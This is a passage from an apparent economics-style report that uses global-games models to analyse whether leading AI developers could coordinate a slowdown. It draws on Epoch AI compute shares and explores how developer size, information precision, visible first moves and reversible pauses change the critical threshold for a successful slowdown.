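Frontier capacity has no agreed measure, but the most natural candidate is computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) how much computing power five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. The figures below are in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, and the last column divides each median by the total for the five.

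| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

On this measure λ is about 0.28, which gives θ* = 0.71 when t = 0.4. The intervals are wide enough that the largest developer may not be OpenAI. If the other four developers are at their medians, Google DeepMind's share could range from 18% to 36%.

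The five companies are also only part of the field. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover Chinese developers, though Epoch AI aims to include any that are competitive at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and all five together probably at less than half. With λ between 0.10 and 0.15, θ* falls to 0.64–0.66. Measuring OpenAI's share against the world total would be right if the remaining chips could readily go into frontier training once the leaders slowed. Much of that capacity now runs recommendation systems, image generators and smaller language models.

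Total compute also includes a lot of work that a slowdown wouldn't affect. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training, which is frontier development, and the other half to serve its products. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), most of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training, so the gap between the two companies is probably narrower in research than in total compute. The documentation also notes that it is unclear how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier AI and the rest of their business. It adds that the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic could change by 10% to 25%, depending on who gets credit for the chips that cloud companies use to run the two developers' models for cloud customers.

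Ranking developers by the compute they own would give a very different order. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Ownership is a poor guide to who decides whether to train the next model, but λ can change quickly when developers rent their compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to what is now SpaceXAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. That contract moved compute equal to about 5% of the five companies' total at the end of 2025 from one developer to another.

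The figures for the end of 2025 are already out of date. Anthropic's spending on cloud compute in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, while OpenAI had committed about $50 billion for all of 2026. A quarter's rate and a year's budget are only roughly comparable, but the two companies are clearly closer in size than they were. They may also be widening their lead over everyone else. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the top two start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

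Capability gaps suggest a much more even field. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists ratings from a public leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that Anthropic's answer would win about 53% of the time.

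Followers are further behind, but by months rather than years. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI puts the open-weight gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

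These gaps cannot be read as values of λ. They are based on released models, and a developer may be using a much stronger one internally. Votes on short answers also measure people's preferences more than a model's research ability. Most importantly, a lead in months indicates how soon others would catch up if the leader paused, while λ is the share of total capacity that would stop. The two are equally relevant only if the danger depends on everyone's combined development rather than on the most advanced model alone.

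### Two or three large developers

By the compute estimates, all five companies hold at least a tenth of the group's total and the top two are nearly equal, so the group isn't one large developer surrounded by small ones. Without OpenAI, the largest, the other four have 72% of the compute, so a slowdown needs no single company unless the required share is higher than that. The two largest together have 54%, and the three largest 74%.

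With a second large developer, each large developer's cutoff depends on the other's as well as on the small developers' cutoff, so the argument above, which reduces everything to x*, no longer works as it stands. Corsetti and colleagues do not analyze this case. They only cite a 1999 paper by Dasgupta on some of the issues that arise with many large players and several rounds of signalling.

One special case follows from results already given. Suppose M equally large developers together hold a share Λ, with the same cost as everyone else, and all have much more precise signals than the small ones. They can predict almost exactly how many small developers will slow, and are unsure only about one another. Among themselves they therefore play the game for several equal developers described earlier, in which the number that must slow can be at most M(1 − t) rounded up. At the critical state,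 a share 1 − t of the small developers slow, as before. Adding the two contributions gives

θ* = Λ × ⌈M(1 − t)⌉/M + (1 − Λ)(1 − t)

For M = 1, this is the formula for a single well-informed large developer. The table shows the effect of dividing half of frontier capacity among more such developers.

| Large developers sharing half of capacity | θ* when t = 0.4 | θ* when t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (small developers only) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
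| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

When t = 0.4, two large developers are as good as one, because each needs only a 40% chance that the other will slow and can have even odds. When t = 0.6, even odds aren't enough, so each slows only if one of them and the small developers could make up the required share without the other, and most of the size effect disappears. Adding a third large developer lowers θ* when t = 0.4 and raises it when t = 0.6, for the same reason that consolidation had uneven effects among a few equal developers.

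This calculation assumes that the large developers are equal in size and far better informed than the rest. Neither assumption fits the compute estimates well, since Anthropic has about two thirds of OpenAI's compute and the remaining companies are not small. When developers are unequal and have similarly precise signals, each pattern of noise still leaves a single outcome, but no general formula like 1 − t + λt predicts it.

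## How unequal information among developers changes the outcome

The formula θ* = 1 − t + λt assumes that the large developer knows far more than its small rivals. Without that advantage, size can matter much less. If t = 0.4, the presence of a company with 28% of capacity (OpenAI's estimated share among the five leading American developers) raises θ* from 0.60 to 0.71 when its signal is far more precise than everyone else's, but leaves θ* at 0.60 when its signal is far less precise. Corsetti and colleagues call this influence of relative precision the information effect. Unequal precision changes nothing in several simpler cases, which help explain where the effect comes from.

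### Where unequal precision makes no difference

Suppose there are only small developers. Half of frontier capacity belongs to developers with good evidence, whose signals have noise σ₁, and half to developers with poor evidence and noise σ₂. In both groups, the marginal developer must believe that the slowdown works with probability t. For the first group this means

F((θ* − x₁*)/σ₁) = t

Because the errors are symmetric, a share 1 − t of the first group has signals below x₁* when the true state is θ*. The same reasoning gives 1 − t for the second group. The total share that slows at θ* is therefore 1 − t, so θ* = 1 − t, as in the benchmark. With a flat prior, this result holds at any noise level and for any number of groups of any size.

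Only the cutoffs differ. With t = 0.4 and normal errors with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.2, the well-informed developers slow at signals up to 0.605 and the poorly informed ones at signals up to 0.651. A poorly informed developer that sees a signal of 0.65 still has a 40% chance that θ is below 0.60, which is enough for it to slow when t = 0.4.

Precision also doesn't affect whether two developers slow when a slowdown needs both, because the probabilities they assign to each other slowing add up to 1 whatever the noise. If one signal becomes noisier, the gap between the two errors varies more, so the cutoffs must be further apart to give each developer the confidence it needs. In the earlier example with costs of 0.7 and 0.2, the cutoffs are about 0.01 apart if both signals have normal noise of 0.01, and about 0.07 apart if one developer's noise is ten times as large. Both developers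 slow in both cases, because the costs add up to less than 1.

Basteck and colleagues extend this result to games in which one player has two choices and the other has any number. For example, one developer might choose only between slowing and continuing, while the other can cut its research by a tenth, a quarter or a half. When the first developer is at its cutoff, it assigns some probability to the second not yet having reached a given step. The second developer, when at that step, assigns the same probability to the first having slowed. If the pattern of noise changes, the second developer's steps can shift so that all these beliefs, and therefore the outcome, stay the same. The guarantee fails if two unequal developers have three choices each.

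With more than two developers, the precision of their information still doesn't matter if a slowdown needs all of them. More precise information can change which developer is likely to be the last to reach its cutoff, but the developers' probabilities of being last still add up to 1.

### How much a better-informed large developer adds

The result changes when one large developer faces many small ones. Corsetti and colleagues prove that, as all signals become very precise, θ* rises steadily with the relative precision r. The table compares a large developer that knows far less than the small ones, one that is equally well informed, and one that knows far more. The column for equal precision comes from solving the paper's limiting equations with normal errors.

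| Cost t | Size λ | No large developer | Knows far less | Equally informed | Knows far more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

A well-informed large developer helps because small developers can predict what it will do. A poorly informed one is hard to predict, even for rivals who know θ almost exactly. At its cutoff, it assigns probability t to the slowdown working. Because the errors are symmetric, it slows with probability 1 − t when the true state is the critical state θ*. With t = 0.4, small developers near that state can expect it to slow only 60% of the time.

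This is enough to derive the values for a large developer that knows far less. A small developer at its cutoff considers every share of the other small ones equally likely to slow. Suppose first that λ is above t, in which case the small developers can't reach θ* by themselves. Together with the large developer, they reach it with probability (1 − θ*)/(1 − λ). Multiplying this by the chance that the large developer slows gives the condition

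(1 − t)(1 − θ*)/(1 − λ) = t, and therefore θ* = 1 − (1 − λ)t/(1 − t)

For λ = 0.5 and t = 0.4, this is 0.67. If λ is at most t, the small developers can sometimes succeed alone, with probability 1 − θ*/(1 − λ). A small developer's total chance of success is this probability plus (1 − t) times the chance that the large developer's help decides the outcome. Setting the total equal to t gives θ* = 1 − t, which does not depend on λ. At t = 0.4, a company with 30% of capacity and very poor information therefore does not raise θ*.

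The formula for λ above t works only if t is below one half. At higher costs, a small developer needs more confidence than the large developer's 1 − t chance of slowing can give it, even if success were otherwise certain. Corsetti and colleagues give no separate result for this case, but their equations imply one, derived here:

θ* = the larger of 1 − t and λ, when t is at least one half

Small developers now wait to slow down until the warning signs are strong enough that the large company will probably slow too. If the required share θ is at most λ, the large company can make the slowdown work alone, so it doesn't need to be confident that anyone else will slow. Above λ it needs help from small developers, but they are too unsure that it will slow to do so themselves unless θ is below their own benchmark of 1 − t. With t = 0.7, a poorly informed company with half of capacity raises θ* from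 0.30 to 0.50, the share it can supply by itself.

A moderate advantage in precision can produce more than half of the possible increase in θ*. With λ = 0.5 and t = 0.4, moving from equal precision to r = 3 raises θ* from 0.75 to 0.78, and the maximum is 0.80. A coalition could reach that ratio by pooling evidence. If nine companies have equally precise signals with independent errors, the average of their signals is three times as precise as each one. The gain is smaller if the members all rely on the same public benchmarks, because averaging doesn't remove errors they share.

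Corsetti and colleagues assume that everyone knows how precise the large player's information is. The information effect depends on this assumption because it works through what small developers expect the large one to do. A laboratory might have excellent internal measurements, but if its rivals think it is guessing, they will treat it as unpredictable.

Under other assumptions, the effect can have the opposite sign. In Bannier's model, giving the large trader more precise information makes a crisis less likely when the market already expects one. Li and Milne (2007) explain in *The Role of Large Players in a Dynamic Currency Attack Game* that Bannier changed the assumption about the central bank's strategy, which made the large and small players' strategies symmetric and allowed an exact solution. The central bank's strategy determines how large an attack has to be, and the reactions of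 governments and customers might similarly determine the share required for a slowdown. The sign of the information effect in AI may therefore depend on how governments and customers react, and the slowdown model assumes very little about that.

### Can an ill-informed company make others more hesitant?

A referee of Corsetti and colleagues' paper suggested that a badly informed large player might make small players less willing to act than if it were absent. Having one large player makes coordination easier, but it may discourage the small players if its choice is only weakly correlated with theirs. Corsetti and colleagues looked for an example by simulating games in which the small players had precise signals and the large player had a noisy one. In some simulations, the differences between the games with and without the large player were smaller than the numerical error. In the others,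 small players were more willing to act with the large player than without it. Corsetti and colleagues considered the results inconclusive.

The conjecture seems to hold when slowing means giving up a lot. In an example worked out for this report, t = 0.8, λ = 0.15 and errors are normal, with noise of 0.1 for small developers and 10 for the large one. The large developer's signal is then almost useless, and near the critical state it slows about 20% of the time. Small developers would slow at signals up to 0.116 if the large developer were absent. Its presence lowers that cutoff to 0.114, because a small developer with a signal of 0.116 would then expect success with a probability just under 0.799, slightly below the 0.8 needed.

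The effect is too small to matter in practice, which may explain why it didn't show up in simulations. When the cost t is well below one half and the small developers' signals are precise, the same calculation gives the opposite result, and these developers become slightly more willing to slow down. θ* still doesn't fall in the limit of vanishing noise.

### Three developers with different information

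With a few unequal companies, the outcome may depend on the noise in their information, as Frankel and colleagues warn. The example below, derived here, shows how much it can depend on which company is better informed.

Three developers hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of frontier capacity and have the same cost t. The required share is 0.7. The largest developer needs only one of the others, either one, to reach it. The two smaller ones can't reach it without the largest because together they hold only 0.5.

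A smaller developer that slows succeeds exactly when the largest slows too. At the highest cost that still allows a slowdown, each smaller developer at its cutoff believes with probability t that the largest will slow. The two-developer result then applies to each pair, so the largest, at its own cutoff, gives each of the others a probability of 1 − t of slowing. It needs at least one of them. If b is the probability it gives to both slowing, the chance of at least one is 2(1 − t) − b. Setting this equal to t gives the highest cost at which all three slow:

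t = (2 − b)/3

The precision of the developers' information affects the limit only through b, which measures how far the largest developer expects the other two to act alike. If the largest is far better informed than the others, it knows θ almost exactly and treats their errors as independent, so b = (1 − t)² and the limit is about 0.62. If it is far worse informed, the other two's estimates differ by little compared with its own uncertainty. It therefore expects either both or neither to slow, which makes two possible partners no better than one. Then b = 1 − t and the limit is 0.50. If all three signals have equal normal noise, the limit is 0.58, because an error in the largest developer's own signal affects its view of both rivals.

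At other required shares, precision doesn't matter at all.

| Required share θ | Who must slow | Highest t if the largest knows far less | Equal precision | Highest t if it knows far more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 0.5 | The largest alone is enough | Any below 1 | Any below 1 | Any below 1 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.7 | The largest and either other | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Above 0.7, up to 0.8 | The two largest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
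| Above 0.8, up to 1 | All three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If t = 0.4, the critical state is 0.8 regardless of which developer has the best information. If t = 0.55, the critical state is 0.7 when the largest developer is at least as well informed as the others, but only 0.5 when it knows far less. Information therefore has a large effect over a narrow range of costs and none elsewhere. The second row also settles the earlier example with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, where a test based on payoffs alone was inconclusive for costs between one third and two thirds. With independent errors, the outcome in that example depends on precision only for costs between 0.50 and 0.62.

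### What a leading laboratory can see

Corsetti and colleagues suggest that a large trader may know more because it can afford research and has contacts in policy circles. A leading AI laboratory has a more direct advantage because it works with its models before releasing them and can observe how much they speed up its own researchers. Rivals and governments mostly see finished products, from which they can learn what a model does for customers but little about how much it helps build the next one.

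Internal measurements widen the information gap between developers. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Outsiders could not have calculated it from released models. The index is still a noisy signal of self-accelerating progress, because Anthropic's own models made the ratings and humans supervise the work Claude leads. A laboratory could also hand a quarter of its work to AI without progressing a quarter faster, if the remaining work limits its speed.

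Measuring acceleration is not enough to know θ, which also depends on other laboratories and on how outsiders would react to a partial slowdown. Governments know better than any laboratory how willing they are to intervene. Each company has exact figures only for itself, but outside researchers can compare companies by a common standard, as Epoch AI does with computing power.

A rough calculation shows how much this limits a leader's advantage. Suppose the danger depends on the average acceleration across the five leading American developers, weighted by Epoch AI's compute estimates. Their accelerations vary independently and by the same amount, and each developer sees its own exactly but knows nothing about the others'. OpenAI, with 28% of the total, would then estimate the danger only about 1.2 times as precisely as SpaceXAI, which has 10%. Their errors would also overlap, since neither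 knows what is happening at the other three, so this ratio isn't quite the model's r. Still, it suggests that seeing one's own laboratory well isn't enough to produce the very high values of r at which the size effect is largest. At equal precision, with OpenAI's share and t = 0.4, θ* is about 0.65.

If only the most advanced model mattered, the company that had it would see almost everything relevant, while its rivals would be guessing. But under that assumption, a slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model is useless unless every developer joins, and among a few developers the precision of their information then makes no difference. So the leader's extra information has a large effect on coordination only if a partial slowdown is enough and the evidence that one is needed remains concentrated in one company. This could happen if, for instance, one laboratory's results were enough to persuade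 regulators to act once most of the industry had slowed.

The best-informed company need not be the largest. Leads in capability have been short since GPT-4, so the company with the most revealing unreleased model may change several times a year. If rivals can't tell which company that is, they can't know r. They may also suspect that a company with a lot of revenue at stake reads its own evidence too optimistically. Such a bias makes the company harder to predict, just as noise does, unless rivals know its size and can allow for it.

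Companies may also differ in when they learn of the danger. In Li and Milne's model, a currency starts to become overvalued at an unknown date, and speculators notice one after another over a period η, without knowing whether they noticed early or late. The currency collapses once a share k of them attack. If the cost c of maintaining an attack is at least as high as the rate g at which the overvaluation grows, each speculator waits (c − g)kη/g after noticing, and the currency collapses kηc/g after the overvaluation began.

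Suppose half the speculators must attack, the news takes a year to reach everyone, and c is twice g. Half of them know after six months, but each waits six months after hearing the news before attacking, so the collapse takes a year. If the news reached everyone in half the time, the collapse would take half as long. For AI companies, c would be the monthly cost of slowing and g the rate at which the reward for slowing in time grows. The comparison is loose, because Li and Milne's model rewards only those who attack before the collapse, whereas here every developer that slows shares in a success. Still, it suggests that companies might wait until well after enough of them had recognised the danger, because none would know how many others had.

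In Li and Milne's model, the large player knows exactly when the overvaluation began. If it chooses to wait, small players wait longer too. A laboratory that recognised acceleration months before its rivals could similarly use that time to prepare a slowdown or extend its lead.

### Why sharing evidence is different from having better private evidence

If a leading laboratory gave its evidence to everyone, each rival would know more about θ, as it would if its own signal became more precise. But each would also know that the others had received the same evidence, and any error in it would mislead all of them in the same direction. Better private signals still leave each developer unsure how its own reading compares with the others', and that uncertainty produces a single outcome. Shared evidence reduces this uncertainty, so sharing it may not help.

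The benchmark with many small developers shows how much this matters. Suppose all of them see a report p, equal to θ plus a normal error with noise s, in addition to private signals with normal noise σ. The share that slows still has to equal θ* at the critical state, but the marginal developer now combines the report with its own signal. The two conditions together give

θ*/s² − Φ⁻¹(θ*)/σ = p/s² + Φ⁻¹(t)√(1/s² + 1/σ²)

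where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The right-hand side is a fixed number once the report is out. If s is large, the left-hand side only falls as θ* rises, so there is one solution. If s is small, the left-hand side falls, rises and falls again, so several values of θ* can satisfy the equation. There is a single solution for every possible report only if σ ≤ √(2π)s², or about 2.5s². With private noise of 0.1, the report must have noise of at least 0.2. A shared report can therefore bring back multiple equilibria even if it is noisier than the evidence each developer already has.

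Let t = 0.4, and suppose the shared report has the same noise as the private signals, 0.1. Combining the report with a private signal reduces each developer's uncertainty about θ from 0.1 to 0.07. If the noise in the private signals had fallen to 0.07 instead, θ* would have stayed at 0.60. With a shared report of p = 0.5, almost all developers slow in one equilibrium, where θ* is close to 1, and almost none do in another, where θ* is close to 0. If the true θ is 0.5, the slowdown would have succeeded with better private signals, but with the shared report it succeeds in only one of the two equilibria.

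Sharing can also help where private signals alone prevent a slowdown, as in the benchmark at θ = 0.8. Its value therefore depends on whether developers would slow down without it and whether they have another reason to expect each other to choose the better equilibrium.

In the three-developer example, a shared report can do harm without creating multiple equilibria. Suppose the largest developer is far better informed than the other two and t = 0.55, so all three slow. An outside body then replaces the two smaller developers' separate assessments with a common one, which is still much less precise than the largest developer's own information. The two now act alike, so the largest no longer has two independent chances that another developer will slow with it. From its point of view, b rises from (1 − t)² to 1 − t, and the highest cost at which all three slow falls from 0.62 to 0.50. All three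 therefore continue, even if the common assessment is more accurate than either of those it replaced.

A company could instead publish how it measures acceleration, what errors it has found and how well its measure has performed, while keeping the latest reading private. Outside evaluators working inside the company could confirm that the measurements are sound. Rivals would then have good reason to expect the company to slow down when the danger warranted it, and could plan accordingly without all receiving the same possibly mistaken reading. But they would have to trust the company to act on its readings, and a company that wanted rivals to slow down while it continued could exploit that trust.

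## What a visible first move by the largest developer does

In the models so far, every developer chooses without seeing what the others do. But a leading company would find it hard to hide a long pause, so its rivals could wait to see what it does before deciding. Corsetti and colleagues allow for this by giving their model two periods. All developers have their private signals from the start, and each can slow in either period. Those that slow can't go back, and slowing late carries no extra penalty over slowing early. Before the second period, everyone sees who slowed in the first.

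### Why small developers wait and the large one doesn't

A small developer can't influence anyone by slowing early. It loses nothing by waiting, and it learns what the large developer has done. Every small developer therefore waits, whatever it expects the others to do.

The large developer then learns nothing by waiting, since nobody else will have moved. But it can influence the small developers by slowing while they watch, so if it slows at all, it does so in the first period.

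As before, the large developer slows if its signal is at or below a cutoff y*. Small developers now use two cutoffs, a higher one if the large developer has slowed and a lower one if it has continued. Each cutoff has its own critical state.

When the large developer moves first and visibly, the small developers learn whether its share λ will count toward the slowdown. They also learn whether its signal was above or below y*, which is evidence about θ. The strength of that evidence depends on how precise the large developer's signal is relative to theirs.

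### A leader that knows less than its followers

If the large developer is far worse informed than the small ones, its move gives them no useful evidence about θ. Only its capacity matters. Once it has slowed, the small developers need only worry about each other. The same was true when a far better-informed large developer chose at the same time as everyone else, so, as Corsetti and colleagues point out, the critical state is also the same:

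θ* = 1 − t + λt after the large developer slows

If the large developer continues, the small ones have to supply the whole required share themselves. That takes a fraction θ/(1 − λ) of them. A small developer at its cutoff, which considers every share of the others equally likely, expects this with probability 1 − θ/(1 − λ). Setting this equal to t gives

θ* = (1 − t)(1 − λ) after the large developer continues

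| Cost t | Size λ | No large developer | After it slows | After it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

A visible refusal therefore hurts the chances of a slowdown, just as visible slowing helps them. Suppose t = 0.4, λ = 0.3, and the required share is 0.5. An industry of small developers would slow. But if a company with 30% of capacity visibly continues, the slowdown fails, even though the remaining 70% would be more than enough.

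Compared with an industry of only small developers, visible slowing raises θ* by λt and visible refusal lowers it by λ(1 − t), so the two critical states are always λ apart. Refusal does less harm than slowing does good when t is above one half, and more when t is below one half, because the small developers would then have coordinated fairly well on their own.

The benefit of going first is clearest for a company that rivals consider ill-informed. At t = 0.4, such a company with 30% of capacity doesn't raise θ* when everyone chooses at once, because the others can't predict what it will do. If it slows first and in public, θ* rises from 0.60 to 0.72.

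### A leader that knows far more

The result is more extreme when the large developer is far better informed. Suppose all the small developers copy it. A slowdown then works whenever θ is 1 or less, so the large developer slows whenever its signal makes it confident enough of that. Its cutoff is

y* = 1 − τG⁻¹(t)

which is close to 1 when its signal is precise. A small developer that sees it slow can infer that θ is almost certainly no higher than 1, and it does better by joining even if its own signal is 1.2. If the large developer continues, the small ones infer that θ is probably above 1, and none of them slows. The critical state is 1 after it slows and 0 after it continues.

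Neither figure depends on λ. In this limit, a company with 5% of capacity would lead the industry as effectively as one with 50%. Size matters only because it makes a company visible and gives it a reason to consider how its choice will affect others.

Most real cases would lie between these limits. The table gives critical states for t = 0.4 and λ = 0.3 as signals become very precise. The figure of 0.89 comes from solving Corsetti and colleagues' conditions with normal errors.

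| The large developer | θ* if all choose at once | θ* after it visibly slows |
|---|---|---|
| Knows far less than the small ones | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Is equally well informed | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Knows far more | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Going first therefore helps even a company with no information advantage. Its signal is as accurate as any small developer's, and the two signals together are stronger evidence than either alone. Corsetti and colleagues plot the two critical states for large players with 10% and 50% of the market. In both cases, the range of states in which the large player decides the outcome widens as its information improves.

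All this requires rivals to see the move. Corsetti and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a trader's reasons for secrecy, such as building a position before prices move against it. An AI company might also slow down in secret for a while if it expected an announced pause to drive away customers, investors or staff. A hidden slowdown has only the smaller effect shown in the middle column. Even an open pause can be hard to verify, because training happens in private and a release can be late for many reasons.

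### How well-informed followers can undermine a leader

Corsetti and colleagues consider only equilibria in which everyone uses cutoffs and correctly expects the others' cutoffs. Kyriazis and Lou (2023), in *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, ask what rational players might do if they can't be sure of each other's strategies. A preliminary draft of their paper was titled *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022).

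The model has one leader and n followers, all of equal weight. The leader moves first and knows the state v exactly, while each follower sees v with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The payoffs extend Carlsson and van Damme's investment example to more players. Any player who acts gets v − 1 plus the fraction of the n other players that act, and any player who does not act gets 0. A high v favours acting, whereas a high θ favours continuing. If v is above 0, everyone gains when everyone acts.

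The best outcome is an equilibrium in which the leader acts whenever v is above 0 and each follower copies the leader regardless of its own signal. A follower that sees the leader act knows that v is positive, so it gets v by acting if the other followers also copy the leader. This is the only equilibrium in which all players use cutoffs.

Followers may still suspect that the others will rely on their own signals instead of copying the leader. For example, suppose one of two followers has a signal of exactly 0 and suspects that the other will act only if its own signal is above 0. Before the leader moves, the first follower estimates v at 0 and gives the other a 50% chance of acting. After the leader acts, the first follower knows that v is positive, so it raises that chance to 75%. Its expected payoff from acting is then its new estimate of v minus 0.125.

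The follower's next move depends on the noise. If σ is 0.3, the leader's move raises the follower's estimate of v from 0 to 0.24. Acting then has an expected payoff of 0.11, so the follower copies the leader despite its suspicion. If σ is 0.05, the estimate rises only to 0.04 and acting has an expected payoff of −0.09. The leader's move has taught the follower little, and it goes back to worrying about the other follower.

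Kyriazis and Lou call these opposing influences the signalling effect and the miscoordination effect. They prove that copying is the only rational behaviour if and only if σ is above a certain level. For normal errors, their equations reduce to

σ > 0.343 × (n − 1)/n

The noise must therefore exceed 0.17 with two followers, 0.26 with four and 0.34 with very many. These are large errors in a model where a player's best choice depends on what the others do only when v is between 0 and 1.

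When followers are better informed than this, the leader may not act even when it knows that v is positive, for fear that they won't join. With four followers and σ = 0.1, it can rationally hold back at any v up to about 0.40. As σ approaches zero, this limit approaches (n − 1)/(2n), or 0.375 for four followers. Followers also become less sure why a leader hasn't acted. It may know that v is negative, or it may think that v is positive but doubt that they will join.

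This complicates Corsetti and colleagues' result that small players blindly follow a well-informed large one. Kyriazis and Lou reach the same prediction when followers have poor information. But when everyone's information is precise, a leader may act alone and lose, or refrain from a move that would have succeeded. The efficient equilibrium still exists, so the theory only shows that such failures are possible. But AI companies have little experience of slowing down together, and it would be optimistic to assume that they correctly predict each other's strategies.

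Without a leader, all the players choose at once and act only when v is above one half. Kyriazis and Lou find that adding a leader, even one with very poor information, never makes the outcome less efficient, because the leader's participation benefits anyone who joins.

They also consider a leader that sees v with some noise. A leader that knows more than the followers is then neither necessary nor sufficient for a single outcome, and the fully efficient result requires the leader to know v almost exactly. That is a demanding condition for AI. In the earlier calculation based on compute shares, OpenAI's estimate of industry-wide acceleration was only about 1.2 times as precise as SpaceXAI's.

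The followers' side of the condition is easier to meet, since the other companies have little hard evidence about how fast the leader's AI research is accelerating. They might be less willing to follow if each later developed good measurements of its own. Kyriazis and Lou don't recommend keeping followers ignorant, because better information can have benefits that their model leaves out. The model also excludes free-riding, so no company in it can gain from a slowdown without taking part.

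### A pause that can end

In both models, the leader can't take back its move. Kyriazis and Lou suggest that this could reflect a commitment or the damage to the leader's reputation if it backed out. AI companies can usually end a pause easily, because they still have the chips and staff.

A simple extension of the slowdown model, worked out here, shows how much this matters. Let t = 0.4 and λ = 0.3, and suppose the large developer is poorly informed and has visibly slowed. The small developers think there is some chance that the large developer will resume, for reasons unrelated to θ, before the slowdown can work.

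| Chance that the large developer resumes | Critical state θ* |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.42 |

A 40% chance that the largest developer will resume after pausing cancels the whole benefit of its going first. A higher chance makes coordination harder than in an industry of only small developers. Giving the pause a fixed length, outside monitoring or a published condition for restarting could therefore matter more than its size.

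The freedom to resume also has an advantage, because a company that can stop pausing if nobody joins risks less by going first and so may do so at weaker warning signs. Eugen Kováč and Jakub Steiner studied this trade-off in *Reversibility in Dynamic Coordination Problems* (2013) and found that the option to reverse can help or hinder efficient coordination.

Grafenhofer and Kuhle note that players in Kováč and Steiner's model can't see each other's actions, and that this keeps the equilibrium unique. Grafenhofer and Kuhle's own model, where choices are both visible and reversible, has multiple equilibria. AI companies can observe each other at least partly, so multiple equilibria could arise among them too.

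Their examples include investors who sign non-binding letters of intent before a large project, which indicate how many will take part when the contract becomes binding. A company's promise to pause if its rivals do is similar. If many companies make that promise, each has more reason to expect the rest to slow, but if few do, others may decline to promise as well. Because the promises aren't binding, the theory doesn't determine which will happen.

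A leader could make a pause binding for a few months and optional after that. Followers could then rely on the leader's capacity staying paused long enough for them to respond, and the leader could still withdraw if nobody joined. The binding period would have to be longer than the time rivals need to confirm the pause and make their own decisions.

### When waiting has a cost

The order of moves in Corsetti and colleagues' model depends on traders losing nothing by waiting. They describe the gap between the two periods as the short time traders need to see and respond to each other's moves. For AI developers, the gap could last months, during which the danger may grow and an early chance to slow down may pass.

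Suppose t = 0.4, a small developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the large one will slow, and the slowdown will work if and only if the large one slows. Slowing immediately has an expected payoff of 0.30. If the small developer waits and then slows only if the large one has, its expected payoff is 0.42, because it avoids the loss of 0.4 if the large developer continues. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the payoff from a successful slowdown by less than about 0.17. If the small developer is 90% confident instead, the limit falls to 0.04.

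When waiting to slow down reduces the benefit of doing so, the developers with the strongest warning signs slow early and the doubtful ones wait. This could help everyone. In *Coordination and Delay in Global Games* (2007), Amil Dasgupta studied a game in which players can delay an irreversible choice to get better information, but receive a smaller reward if they do. He found that as the noise in players' information vanishes, the option to delay makes coordination failures less common than when everyone has to choose at once.

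If developers lose something by waiting, the argument that the largest will go first is also weaker. In the original model, it moves first because the small developers all wait, so it can't learn anything from them. If some of them slow early, the large developer may prefer to see how many do before deciding. Two companies of similar size may each hope that the other will take the risk of going first. Both may then wait past the point at which either would have slowed had it been the only possible leader.

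### When the leader and its followers want different things

A public move is also harder to interpret if the company making it wants something that its rivals don't. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) considers a policymaker that defends the status quo against many small players who want to overturn it. Before they act, the policymaker can make attacking less rewarding for them, though this also hurts the policymaker. For example, a central bank might raise interest rates to defend its currency. The players see this and try to infer how strong the policymaker is.

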